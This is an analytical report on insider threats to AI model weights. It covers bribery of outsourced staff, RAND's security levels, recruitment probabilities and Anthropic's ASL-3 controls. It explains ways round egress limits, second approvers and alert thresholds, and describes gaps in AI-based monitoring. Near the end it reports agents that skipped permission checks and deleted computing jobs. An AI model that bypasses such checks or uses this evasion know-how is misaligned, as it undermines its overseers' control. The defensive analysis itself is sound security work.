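CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, dismissed an insider in October 2025 after finding that he had shared pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. The case became public in November, when a criminal group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted the screenshots on Telegram (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*). According to KrebsOnSecurity, the group steals data from large companies and publicly extorts them.

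Members of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed to have paid $25,000 for material from a CrowdStrike insider, including screenshots and single sign-on cookies, according to Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters*. A browser uses these cookies to prove that someone has already logged in, so a thief with a valid one may be able to use the insider's account without a password.

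The group presented the screenshots as evidence that it had broken in through another company's software. CrowdStrike called this false. Information Age reported that the company said nobody had compromised its systems and that it had referred the insider to the police. The $25,000 figure comes from the criminals, who had reason to exaggerate it because a reputation for paying well could attract more insiders.

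### Why criminals bribe outsourced staff

TaskUs agents in India earned between $500 and $700 a month, according to a source who spoke to Weiss and Roberts. The lawsuit alleges that the criminals paid $200 a picture. At that rate, an agent could earn a month's wages by photographing three or four accounts.

The complaint also says that one employee sometimes photographed 200 accounts in a day. At the full price of $200 per picture, she would have earned $40,000 that day, at least roughly five years' pay. That seems implausibly high, since staff could be bribed for far less, so either figure may be exaggerated. But even a tenth of the alleged price would have been a large bribe by local standards.

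Criminal groups target outsourced support agents partly because their pay is low, but also because many agents have similar access, so a recruiter whom one agent turns down can try another. An agent may also feel little loyalty to a client whose offices they have never visited. The client has less control over outsourced agents than over its own staff, because another company hires, supervises and disciplines them.

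Criminals can also divide the work. Weiss and Roberts exchanged messages with a man who claimed to be one of the Coinbase hackers and a member of the Comm, a loose network of mostly young, English-speaking criminals. He said his team bribed the agents, collected the data and passed it to others who specialised in tricking customers, and that the groups agreed to split the proceeds. Two security researchers who had also spoken with him found him credible, but his account remains unconfirmed.

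A small bribe is worthwhile in this arrangement because the recruiter has partners ready to use each record and does not need to keep the same insider for years. A single payment may be enough if the data is immediately valuable, and the criminals lose little if the company then dismisses the insider.

The Coinbase criminals probably had other plans for making money besides extortion. White notes that security researchers had been warning for months that scammers appeared to have private Coinbase data. The ransom demand came about four months after the layoffs in Indore. The criminals may have turned to extortion once they could no longer get new records, although there is no direct evidence of their reasoning.

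### How criminals and states differ

An aide to Saudi Arabia's crown prince spent about six months building a relationship with Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter before giving him a watch. Kriuchkov's plot lasted less than six weeks. A state can wait because it may want a source who will remain useful for years. A criminal group needs to recover its money, and stolen data loses value as customers learn about the scam and change their details.

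A government has reason to hide a theft, but criminals who demand a ransom have to reveal it, and those who want attention may also publish evidence. The Comm's members often want notoriety as much as money, according to Weiss and Roberts. The public record therefore likely overstates the share of thefts committed by criminals rather than governments.

Criminals have little reason to protect an insider they have already used. A state, by contrast, might help a valuable source leave the country, as Saudi Arabia may have done for Ali Alzabarah. After the insider at CrowdStrike lost his job, the group publicly posted the pictures he had supplied. Staff who knew how readily criminals expose the people they bribe might be less likely to accept an offer.

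States and criminals can still end up working together. The Russian government is a customer of the broker that bought Williams's tools, and a criminal group could sell to a similar buyer. A company that learns of a small-time criminal's clumsy bribe therefore can't assume that the stolen files would stay with criminals.

### Contractors at AI companies

AI companies also use outside workers, who have very different levels of access. Customer support staff may see customers' details, people who rate models' answers may use an unreleased model, and technicians who maintain data centres may have physical access to the machines that hold the weights.

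A phone camera is enough to steal customer records or a page of research notes, but it is far too slow for stealing model weights. If each photograph of a screen captured 10,000 characters of data, copying a two-terabyte model would take 200 million photographs, or more than 2,700 years at 200 a day.

To get the weights, criminals would have to bribe one of the few people who can copy them, or use someone with less access to get further into the network. A less privileged insider could plant malware, as Kriuchkov wanted, or hand over login cookies like those the CrowdStrike hackers claimed to have bought. Other staff could therefore still help criminals even if access to the weights is strictly limited, but the criminals would have to do much more after the bribe.

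An AI company can limit its suppliers' access to what each task requires and can itself check for unusual use. Coinbase's experience also suggests comparing incidents across suppliers, because two dismissals at one contractor may look like ordinary misconduct until another contractor reports the same thing.

None of these cases involved an AI developer, so none is a confirmed example of criminals trying to buy access to model weights. No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but attempts may have gone unreported. An employee who refuses a bribe may never mention it, and a company that learns of the offer may have no duty to disclose it.

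### What criminals could do with model weights

A criminal group with stolen weights could threaten to publish them unless the developer paid. It could prove that it had them by sending a small portion for the developer to compare with its own copy. The threat would be serious, because the developer could not recall a published model. Even if the developer paid, the group could keep a copy and demand more later, or sell it to someone else.

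Selling the weights to a government or a company might bring in more than a ransom. A government could run the model in secret, while a company would take a greater legal risk, especially if it sold a service based on the stolen model. Either buyer would want proof that the files were genuine, so the group might first have to run the model and let the buyer test it with prompts.

The group would also have to decide whether to sell the weights or extort the developer first. A secret buyer would pay less after a public ransom demand, because the developer would know about the theft and could look for the culprit. If the group sold first, it could still try to extort the developer, but that might anger a buyer who had paid for secrecy. The price would fall as newer models appeared, so the group would have good reason to sell quickly.

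Criminals would need expensive hardware to run the model themselves, but not a data centre. A trillion-weight model needs two terabytes of fast memory for the weights alone. Nvidia's H200, a chip made for AI servers, has 141 gigabytes, so holding the weights would take at least 15 chips. Two standard servers with eight chips each would have about 250 gigabytes left for the prompts and calculations. If renting a chip cost $3 an hour, the 16 chips would cost about $35,000 a month.

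Compressing the model to half a byte per weight could lower the cost. The model would shrink to 500 gigabytes and fit on four of these chips, though its answers might get worse. A larger model or thousands of paying users would require more hardware. These figures cover only running a finished model, and training one from scratch takes far more computing power.

Removing the safeguards would add to the expense, but probably not prohibitively. Retraining every weight with a common method takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, or more than 110 H200s for this model. The group could instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. A group that stole a helpful-only version could skip this step.

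A gang that can steal millions of dollars could probably afford the chips to run a stolen model. It might have more trouble finding engineers who could make the model work, particularly if the insider had not supplied the developer's code or if that code was written for unusual hardware. The model would be worth stealing only if it were much better than free models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, at something the gang wanted to do, such as finding software flaws or running scams.

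### When an employee reports the offer

The Tesla employee's report stopped the attack before the malware reached the network, and it led the FBI to a suspect who was still in the United States. Coinbase's monitoring could identify an agent only after they had opened a customer's record, and by then they might already have photographed it.

Reporting is especially effective against a group that needs to recruit several people. If the group approaches ten people, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the offer, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will do so. A recruiter who approaches only trusted friends faces a lower risk, which may be why the alleged conspiracy at TaskUs relied on employees to recruit their colleagues.

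Multi-party authorisation makes reporting more useful, because an outsider who has bribed one engineer may have to make an offer to a second, who could report it to the police.

Contractors need a way to report an approach directly to the AI company. If the allegations about TaskUs's managers are true, an agent who told a supervisor about a bribe might have been informing one of the conspirators. Staff also need to know that they will not lose their jobs for reporting. TaskUs laid off 226 people although it said it had found only two thieves, and workers who expect that response have a reason to keep quiet about an offer they turned down.

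## RAND's security levels and what they ask against recruited insiders

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) graded attackers from OC1 to OC5 and defences from SL1 to SL5, so that a company could work out which attackers its controls should stop. AI companies had already published policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models, but those policies did not list concrete measures. RAND offered its levels as a rough guide, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

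The report draws mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies and six for governments on national security, but only two specialised in insider threats. The experts generally agreed that insiders posed a significant risk. They disagreed much more about how feasible it was to recruit people than about ordinary hacking, so RAND's figures on recruitment are informed guesses.

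### Where a recruited insider fits on the scale

RAND grades attackers by the resources behind an operation. OC1 is roughly one person with limited security expertise, a few days and $1,000. OC2 is a capable individual with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC4 is 100 people with a year, $10 million and the help of a state. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers the few operations those powers care about most, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

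RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same. Insiders have much less money and expertise than a syndicate but significant access, such as that of a senior member of the research team.

An insider who works with outsiders is harder to place on RAND's scale of attackers than one who acts alone, because collusion combines a syndicate's resources with an insider's access. An insider recruited by a state belongs higher still. Each grade includes the capacities of those below it, so an OC4 operation can have an employee's access as well as its 100 professionals. SL3 covers a disgruntled engineer acting alone, but if an intelligence service recruits the same engineer, the company needs SL4 or SL5. A company could easily miss this distinction, because RAND's definition says that SL3 should stop "insider threats", which can be read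 as covering everyone on its staff.

### How feasible RAND thinks recruitment is

RAND's 38 ways to steal weights fall into nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking, such as running unauthorised code and stealing passwords. The others cover attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence. The security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, contributed to the report, which estimates each method's chance of success for a single operation. The estimates for methods that work through people are:

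| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Extortion | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Placing a candidate | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Leverage over the company | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
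| Access approved by its leaders | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% |

In these estimates, an attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. This is not the same as the chance of stealing a model. The imagined target is an average technology company with SL1 defences, so a well-defended AI company should do better. The estimates are for the attackers in each grade who are best at the method.

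An amateur attacker is estimated to have about an even chance of tricking an employee into helping but little chance of bribing one.

RAND's category of bribes and cooperation includes people who help out of belief or grievance. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, motivated at first by her opposition to American policy in Central America. Recruiters can exploit such beliefs without revealing whom they work for. A foreign agent might pose as a transparency campaigner to an engineer who thinks the company is too secretive, or as an opponent of rapid AI development to one who fears it. The engineer's loyalty to the company is then less of an obstacle, and an engineer who reports the approach will probably misidentify who was behind it.

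That engineer would still be colluding, because he knows he is helping an outsider. But RAND also counts an employee who takes money to try out a supposed new product, unaware that it is part of an attack. The 60 to 80 per cent figure therefore includes some unwitting help as well as collusion.

Extortion scores the same as bribery, partly because it can require few resources. Even a minor criminal can find out where an engineer lives and threaten violence. An outsider with no leverage over an employee can create some by persuading the employee to copy one apparently harmless file and then threatening to report it.

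Placing a candidate takes longer, because a state may train people for years before they apply for a sensitive job. Employers look for similar qualifications, so the state can start training them before it has chosen a target company. RAND thinks criminal syndicates would rarely manage this and that the most capable states usually would.

The last two methods work through the company's leadership. An investor could promote a partnership that requires the company to install the investor's software, or an outsider could pay executives to secretly grant access. Monitoring engineers more closely would not stop either method, so at SL4 RAND recommends that companies vet their investors and other people with influence over the company.

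RAND also uses these estimates to decide where to introduce each defence, generally at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with the method that defence is meant to stop. Defences against bribery and extortion therefore start at SL3, and defences against planted hires at SL4.

### What a company has to add at each level

SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice. Employees get only the access their roles require, and the company logs who opens the weights. At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and records sensitive actions in a log that nobody can edit. The whole relevant development team can still have access.

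RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 is meant to stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company at SL2 is likely to have records that help convict a thief, as Google had in Linwei Ding's case, but few ways to stop a trusted employee from copying the weights.

At SL3, RAND wants even authorised staff to work through software interfaces that make copying the weights difficult, because anyone who can open a weight file can copy it. An interface for ordinary use accepts text and returns the model's answer. One for further training lets researchers send in data and corrections without seeing the weights.

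Such an interface needs careful design, because an engineer could extract every weight by repeatedly running a command that returns just one. Researchers who need more freedom can run their own code on a server that limits the code's output, or work in a sealed room with no network connection and no storage devices allowed in or out.

These rules would disrupt research. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights, so none of the permitted arrangements would allow it, except perhaps the sealed room.

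SL3 also limits how many people have the riskier kinds of access. Up to 100 may run their own code with limited output, 50 may work directly with the weights in the isolated setting, and 20 may make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces would narrow this disagreement, because a researcher who can use the weights but not copy them is much less dangerous.

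### Multi-party authorisation

A company sometimes has a good reason to copy all the weights, for example when it opens a data centre. At SL3, several people must approve each such copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They agree in advance how many copies to make, and the company monitors and records the copying.

At least two people must also approve changes to sensitive code. Otherwise, a single engineer could remove the interface's limits and then copy the weights. RAND warns that the rule is useless if someone can get around it with an emergency override or by editing the files directly. Security staff should also review sensitive actions before they take effect, though this can cause significant delays.

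An outsider who has recruited one engineer may find it easier to have that engineer deceive the second approver than to recruit another insider. An engineer could approve a friend's request to copy weights as readily as Ding's colleague scanned Ding's badge for him, especially if such requests were common and a deadline was close.

The second approver should therefore know where the copy is going and be able to confirm the reason with someone other than the person asking. Choosing an approver from another team would also help. A junior engineer who has to approve a manager's request is a weak check, as is a manager who approves dozens of requests a day without reading them.

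### Confidential computing

Encryption usually protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the data to use it. An administrator who controls the machine may then be able to read a model's weights from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. Before the weights are loaded, the processor produces a signed report identifying the code running there. A separate system checks the report and releases the decryption key only if the code matches an approved version. The model can then answer prompts without exposing its weights to the people who maintain the server.

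An insider could still attack the people and equipment that this arrangement relies on. Someone who could change the approved code might make it write out the weights, so changes to that code still need multi-party authorisation. An attacker might also tamper with the chip. RAND and Irregular estimate that OC4 attackers have a 20 to 40 per cent chance of defeating physical protections in hardware, and OC5 attackers a 40 to 60 per cent chance.

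RAND puts confidential computing in SL4 but also lists it as an urgent measure for companies. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology would be a major improvement if companies implemented it correctly. In mid-2024, more than two years ago, they considered it immature and not yet ready for models in public use.

### Insider programmes and tests

The remaining SL3 measures are meant to make recruitment less likely and easier to notice. The company checks every employee's background, and every six months it extensively screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Repeated screening might catch someone who, like Peter Williams, starts stealing years after being hired.

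Companies should also teach staff how to recognise an approach and where to report it. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on people convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40 per cent of cases, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Better reporting could help in those cases, but in most of the cases studied, either nobody noticed anything or nobody later said so.

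To deter misuse, RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights. A related measure is the honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when someone opens it. Many of RAND's experts thought honeypots were ineffective. Honeypots seem particularly weak against insiders who already have access to the real weights and have no reason to look for another copy.

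Red-teaming, in which a company pays skilled outsiders to attack it, tests whether these defences work together. At SL3 the testers get employee credentials and the system's design and code, so they can imitate a malicious insider. This is a better test than an attack from the internet, though testers cannot easily find out whether a real employee would accept a bribe. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and testers with experience of intelligence agencies.

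SL4 also uses hardware to protect the monitoring logs and bans devices near the machines that hold the weights. Both measures would have made it harder for Williams to copy files onto a portable drive unnoticed. SL4 requires four independent layers of defence, up from two at SL3, and each should hold even if all the others fail. Against an insider, two layers are independent only if no one person can switch off both.

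### The arithmetic of recruitment

A simple calculation shows why RAND asks for both fewer people with access and a second approver. Suppose 1,000 people can copy a model's weights, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of agreeing to help an outsider during a given period. The percentage is purely illustrative. If n is the number of people, p is the chance for each, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's, then:

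Chance of at least one recruit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Chance of at least two recruits = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that everyone refuses, and np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that exactly one person agrees. The table gives the results for 1,000 people and for the three limits in SL3.

| People with access | At least one recruit | At least two recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
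| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Reducing the group from 1,000 people to 50 makes it about 13 times less likely to contain at least one recruit and more than 200 times less likely to contain at least two. If copying the weights takes one recruit in the larger group and two in the smaller, the chance that the group contains enough recruits falls from 63 per cent to 0.12 per cent.

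The calculation also helps explain RAND's high estimates for bribery. In a company of 1,000, if each employee had only about a 0.09 to 0.16 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of finding at least one willing employee would be 60 to 80 per cent. The outsider would probably succeed even if almost everyone were loyal, provided it could approach them all without anyone reporting it.

The figure of 0.12 per cent is too low, because people do not make these decisions independently. Ahmad Abouammo, for example, introduced his Saudi contact to a colleague at Twitter. Suppose a lone recruit in the group of 50 has a 10 per cent chance of bringing in a colleague. The chance of exactly one initial recruit is about 4.8 per cent, so introductions add 0.48 percentage points and raise the risk of a pair to 0.6 per cent, five times the original figure. In the group of 1,000, the same assumption raises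 the risk only from 26 to 30 per cent, because two independent recruits were already fairly likely.

A recruit may also deceive the second approver. If that works 20 per cent of the time and nobody recruits a colleague, the risk in the group of 50 is about 1.1 per cent. If the recruit can try both deception and recruiting a colleague, the risk is about 1.5 per cent, or 12 times the original figure. The second approver is still worthwhile, because without one the risk would be 4.9 per cent.

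A shared grievance could make several people willing at once. For example, a crisis such as mass layoffs might have a 10 per cent chance of happening, and each of the 50 people might have a 1 per cent chance of agreeing if it did and no chance otherwise. The average chance per person would still be 0.1 per cent, but the risk of at least two recruits would rise to 0.9 per cent.

The outsider can also focus its recruiting on the smaller group. If it puts the same effort into 50 people that it would have spread over 1,000, and this makes each of them 20 times as likely to agree, the chances return to 64 per cent for one recruit and 26 per cent for two, so restricting access would have achieved nothing by itself. Restricting access should work better against volunteers like Williams, whose willingness to sell did not depend on a recruiter's attention. It also lets a company screen people far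 more thoroughly, because it has only 50 to check instead of 1,000.

Some of the simplifications make the risk look too high. Two recruits may work for different outsiders and never learn of each other, or may lack the authority to approve the same action. A second approver offers much less protection when the two people are friends, share a manager or have the same grievance, and this matters more than the exact percentages.

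### Why knowledge is harder to confine

A RAND report published on 20 July 2026 applies the same approach to algorithmic insights. It identifies 44 ways to obtain them, again in nine categories, and proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five grades of attacker.

According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that learned a year's worth of algorithmic insights could in principle train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power.

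The participants in this study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. Amateurs' chance of stealing model weights through bribery was estimated at no more than 20 per cent. The difference makes sense because employees can give away insights by accident, for example in a conference talk.

The main SL3 controls also have no good equivalent for knowledge. An interface can let researchers use weights without reading them, but researchers cannot apply a new training technique without learning how it works. A company can require two people to approve copying a file, but it cannot require approval for remembering the contents. Employees take their knowledge with them when they leave for another job.

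RAND's main answer to recruited insiders is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that fewer people know all of it. Suppose 100 people know a complete method, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of helping an outsider. The chance that at least one will do so is 9.5 per cent. If the company splits the method into two halves and gives each half to a separate group of 50, an outsider needs a recruit in each group. The chance of that is about 0.24 per cent.

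However, someone has to put the halves together. If five managers know the whole method, the chance of recruiting at least one of them is 0.5 per cent, about twice the chance of recruiting someone in each group. The calculation also assumes that half a method is useless, which is often untrue because a rival's researchers may be able to work out the rest.

Compartmentalisation slows research, because people cannot build on ideas they have not heard. The two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary business security. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, an insider programme and separate network segments. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company may need isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects these restrictions to affect daily work more than equivalent protection for model weights would, and thinks companies might need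 the government's help with some of them.

Protecting insights also requires adequately securing the weights, because anyone who obtains the weights may be able to infer some of the methods behind them. But the two can have different security levels. In RAND's example, a company aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

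The recorder that OpenAI found in a conference room shows the risk of that choice. SL3 calls for thorough sweeps for unauthorised devices, perhaps monthly, but lists them among the measures that protect weights. A company could sweep every data centre on schedule and still miss a recorder in a room where its executives discuss research.

### What levels companies have reached

RAND's 2024 report does not assign a level to any named company, but it says that leading AI companies had not yet fully implemented a set of urgent measures, including limiting the number of people with access, hardening interfaces and setting up insider-threat programmes. Most of these measures belong to SL3, which implies that the companies as a group had not fully reached that level in mid-2024. RAND and Irregular thought most of the measures were feasible within about a year if companies prioritised them.

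The 2026 report is slightly more encouraging about the lower levels. RAND says most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures these levels require. It says companies can probably begin implementing ISL3 now, which suggests that many have not finished. These are cautious generalizations about the industry, and RAND did not audit the companies.

Evidence about individual companies is patchy. The complaints to Reuters about OpenAI's main code repository suggest weak compartmentalisation there, though the company says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers have no public security commitments, so outsiders have no commitments from them to compare with RAND's levels.

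RAND was clear in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5, the highest security level. It thought some of the necessary measures could take five years to develop and put in place, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

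## What Anthropic's security standard covers and what it leaves out

Under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, Anthropic commits to protecting the weights of its most capable models against most thieves, but not against the employees with the best access or those recruited by a foreign state. The standard is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI.

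The company first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the concern was that a model might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but the model's test results were too strong to rule it out.

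Part of ASL-3 deals with users who try to get dangerous help from a released model. The security part covers only theft of the model's weights. Anthropic says its wider security programme protects its other secrets, but ASL-3 sets no requirements for protecting them.

### Which attackers the standard covers

ASL-3 security covers activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It also covers state-sponsored hacking that isn't aimed at Anthropic in particular. It excludes state programmes that target the company, whether through new hacking techniques or by compromising an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build attacks on software flaws nobody else knows about.

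Anthropic classifies insiders as basic or sophisticated by their access to the systems that process model weights, not by their skill. Sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access, so the group includes a new engineer who can request an hour on one of these systems. All other insiders are basic, even a salesperson who is an expert hacker.

The standard covers basic insiders and excludes sophisticated ones. It also excludes "state-compromised insiders", whatever their access. Together, these rules leave only one kind of insider covered:

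| Insider's access to systems that process weights | Acting alone or with criminals | Recruited by a state |
|---|---|---|
| None | Covered | Excluded |
| Permanent, or temporary on request | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic's security standard covers criminal gangs and basic insiders separately, and its list of attack methods includes coercing employees. It therefore presumably covers a gang that recruits a basic insider, though it does not specifically mention an employee who works with a gang.

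Peter Williams had "super user" access to his employer's hacking tools, and would have counted as a sophisticated insider under Anthropic's standard if those tools had been model weights. Ahmad Abouammo's job in media partnerships would probably have made him a basic insider, but the standard still wouldn't have covered him because he was working for Saudi Arabia.

Anthropic cannot tell from an employee's request to copy the weights who is paying that employee, so it cannot apply one set of controls to a criminal group's recruit and another to a state's. The exclusions limit the protection the company claims to provide, but an excluded insider may still face its controls.

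### How the exclusion grew

Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. This was a large change in practice, because the old wording had not excluded an engineer with access to the model weights who sold them to a gang. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision.

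Eight days later Anthropic announced that ASL-3 was in force and called it suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". A gang that bribed an engineer with the right access would surely be such an attacker, but the standard would no longer cover the engineer.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change. The weapons risk behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

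This explanation considers how many people could steal the weights, but not how many could receive them. A single employee who published the weights would make them available to everyone, and Anthropic could not undo the release the way it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic warns in its report on activating ASL-3 that attackers with stolen weights could run a model without the company's monitoring or safeguards. The argument is more convincing for an employee recruited by a government, because the government would probably keep the weights to itself.

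Anthropic also considered models that could automate the work of junior AI researchers. It argued that such models were dangerous mostly because they would sabotage the company from within, which does not depend on anyone stealing them. This argument leaves out the possibility that a state steals a model to speed up its own AI research. The company's current policy accounts for theft by states, though for models that can automate much more of the research.

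The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. The dates alone cannot prove this, since a company might reasonably clarify a standard before putting it into effect. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but argues that the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a pending event prompts the change. He was writing about later changes to Anthropic's risk thresholds, but the objection applies equally to the footnote.

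In 2025 Anthropic said that its models did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. In its February 2026 risk report, it gave a different reason for lacking this protection, writing that stopping such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both statements can be true, but the later one implies that Anthropic needs a plan to build the protection, which it could leave out indefinitely if it still considered it unnecessary.

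### How the controls affect a colluding employee

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3, and the February 2026 report describes ten of them in more detail. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked in security or related roles.

Four of the standard's controls check that the right person is using the right equipment. Employees log in with physical security keys, and only approved devices can connect to systems that hold weights. Users of privileged accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations. These controls make it harder for a criminal to use a stolen password or login cookie, but a colluding employee can pass all four by logging in at work with her own laptop and key.

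Another control lets only approved software run on employees' devices. It might have blocked the malware that Egor Kriuchkov wanted a Tesla employee to install. It would do less against an employee who could copy the weights with software she already used for her job.

Two-party control, Anthropic's version of multi-party authorisation, is a more direct obstacle. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Anthropic defines anyone who can make such a request as a sophisticated insider, the group its standard excludes. The control could therefore slow these insiders down, although Anthropic does not claim that it would stop them.

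Anthropic redacted part of the public description for public safety, and the rest does not explain how the company chooses the second person, so outsiders cannot tell how independent that approver is.

The company also restricts where cloud systems can store weights, separates networks by sensitivity and checks central logs for unusual activity. In October 2024 it announced non-binding plans for simulated insider attacks, fake weights to catch intruders, and an insider-threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks. It also planned regular sweeps for surveillance devices, which might find a recorder like the one at OpenAI.

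The ten controls appear again in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to the cybersecurity blog rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six. The redactions keep a list of weaknesses from attackers, but they also prevent outsiders from judging whether the controls would work against an insider.

An independent reviewer could read the caveats without publishing them. The policy requires such a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can largely automate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also request a review, but thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August report.

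### What an egress limit can achieve

The remaining control is an egress limit. Most of ASL-3 follows established security practice, but Anthropic considers this measure more experimental. The time needed to send a model's weights under such a limit is:

Seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at one megabit a second. The table also shows a model stored at two bytes per weight and one compressed to half a byte per weight.

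| Size of the model | 100 megabits a second | 10 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 19 days | 185 days |
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 9 days | 93 days |
| 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 5 days | 46 days |

An insider who could compress the weights before sending them would cut the transfer time in proportion. An insider could also try to send them through several machines at once. Ten machines, each limited to one megabit a second, can together send ten megabits a second, so the limit has to apply to the whole protected network.

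Legitimate traffic makes it difficult to set the limit that low. A public service sending 100,000 answers at once, each at 200 characters a second, would produce about 160 megabits a second of ordinary text. A thief who disguised the weights as extra traffic equal to a tenth of that could send a terabyte in less than six days. The company therefore has to know what each stream of data is for before it can distinguish a large theft from heavy legitimate use. Anthropic says that introducing the limits forced it to trace how data leaves its systems, which also improved its ability to detect attacks.

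A slow transfer helps the company only if somebody notices it in time. Google took nineteen months to discover the first of Linwei Ding's uploads. At one megabit a second, a thief could send about six terabytes in that time. An insider who knew the alert threshold could stay just below it and wait, while an outsider who had broken in would have more reason to hurry.

In a May 2025 report, Anthropic called its limits "preliminary". It expected them eventually to become low enough to make stealing the weights unnoticed very difficult, which implies they were not yet that low. Neither that report nor Anthropic's February 2026 description of the limits gives a speed, so outsiders cannot tell which column of the table is closest to the truth.

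Someone who can reach the storage hardware can avoid the limit, as Williams did with his portable drive. Anthropic's models also run on cloud services owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some of the people who can touch the machines work for other companies. ASL-3 requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. But according to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its exposure was growing as it added computing power from providers with uneven security.

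### Monitoring and contractors

Anthropic also uses AI models to monitor how its staff and their AI agents use its models. According to rud.is, one monitor checks a quarter of the important actions that agents take through common coding tools, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. Anthropic mainly aims to catch models that misbehave, so the monitor may miss a model that is faithfully helping a dishonest employee.

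One incident shows how much this monitoring can miss. Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of AI when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led that agent to start others that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. The company found the unmonitored agents only because of the deletions. Nothing suggests that the employee meant harm, but an insider with the same exemption could have told agents to look for valuable files without leaving a record of the instructions. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably stop agents from skipping those checks.

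Another gap became clear when a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including about two weeks' access to the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and acted within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors took no weights, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented the incident. Nobody has publicly linked the contractors to a government or criminal group.

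### The plan for more capable models

Anthropic's current policy has one column for what the company plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company does not unconditionally promise to meet the industry recommendations.

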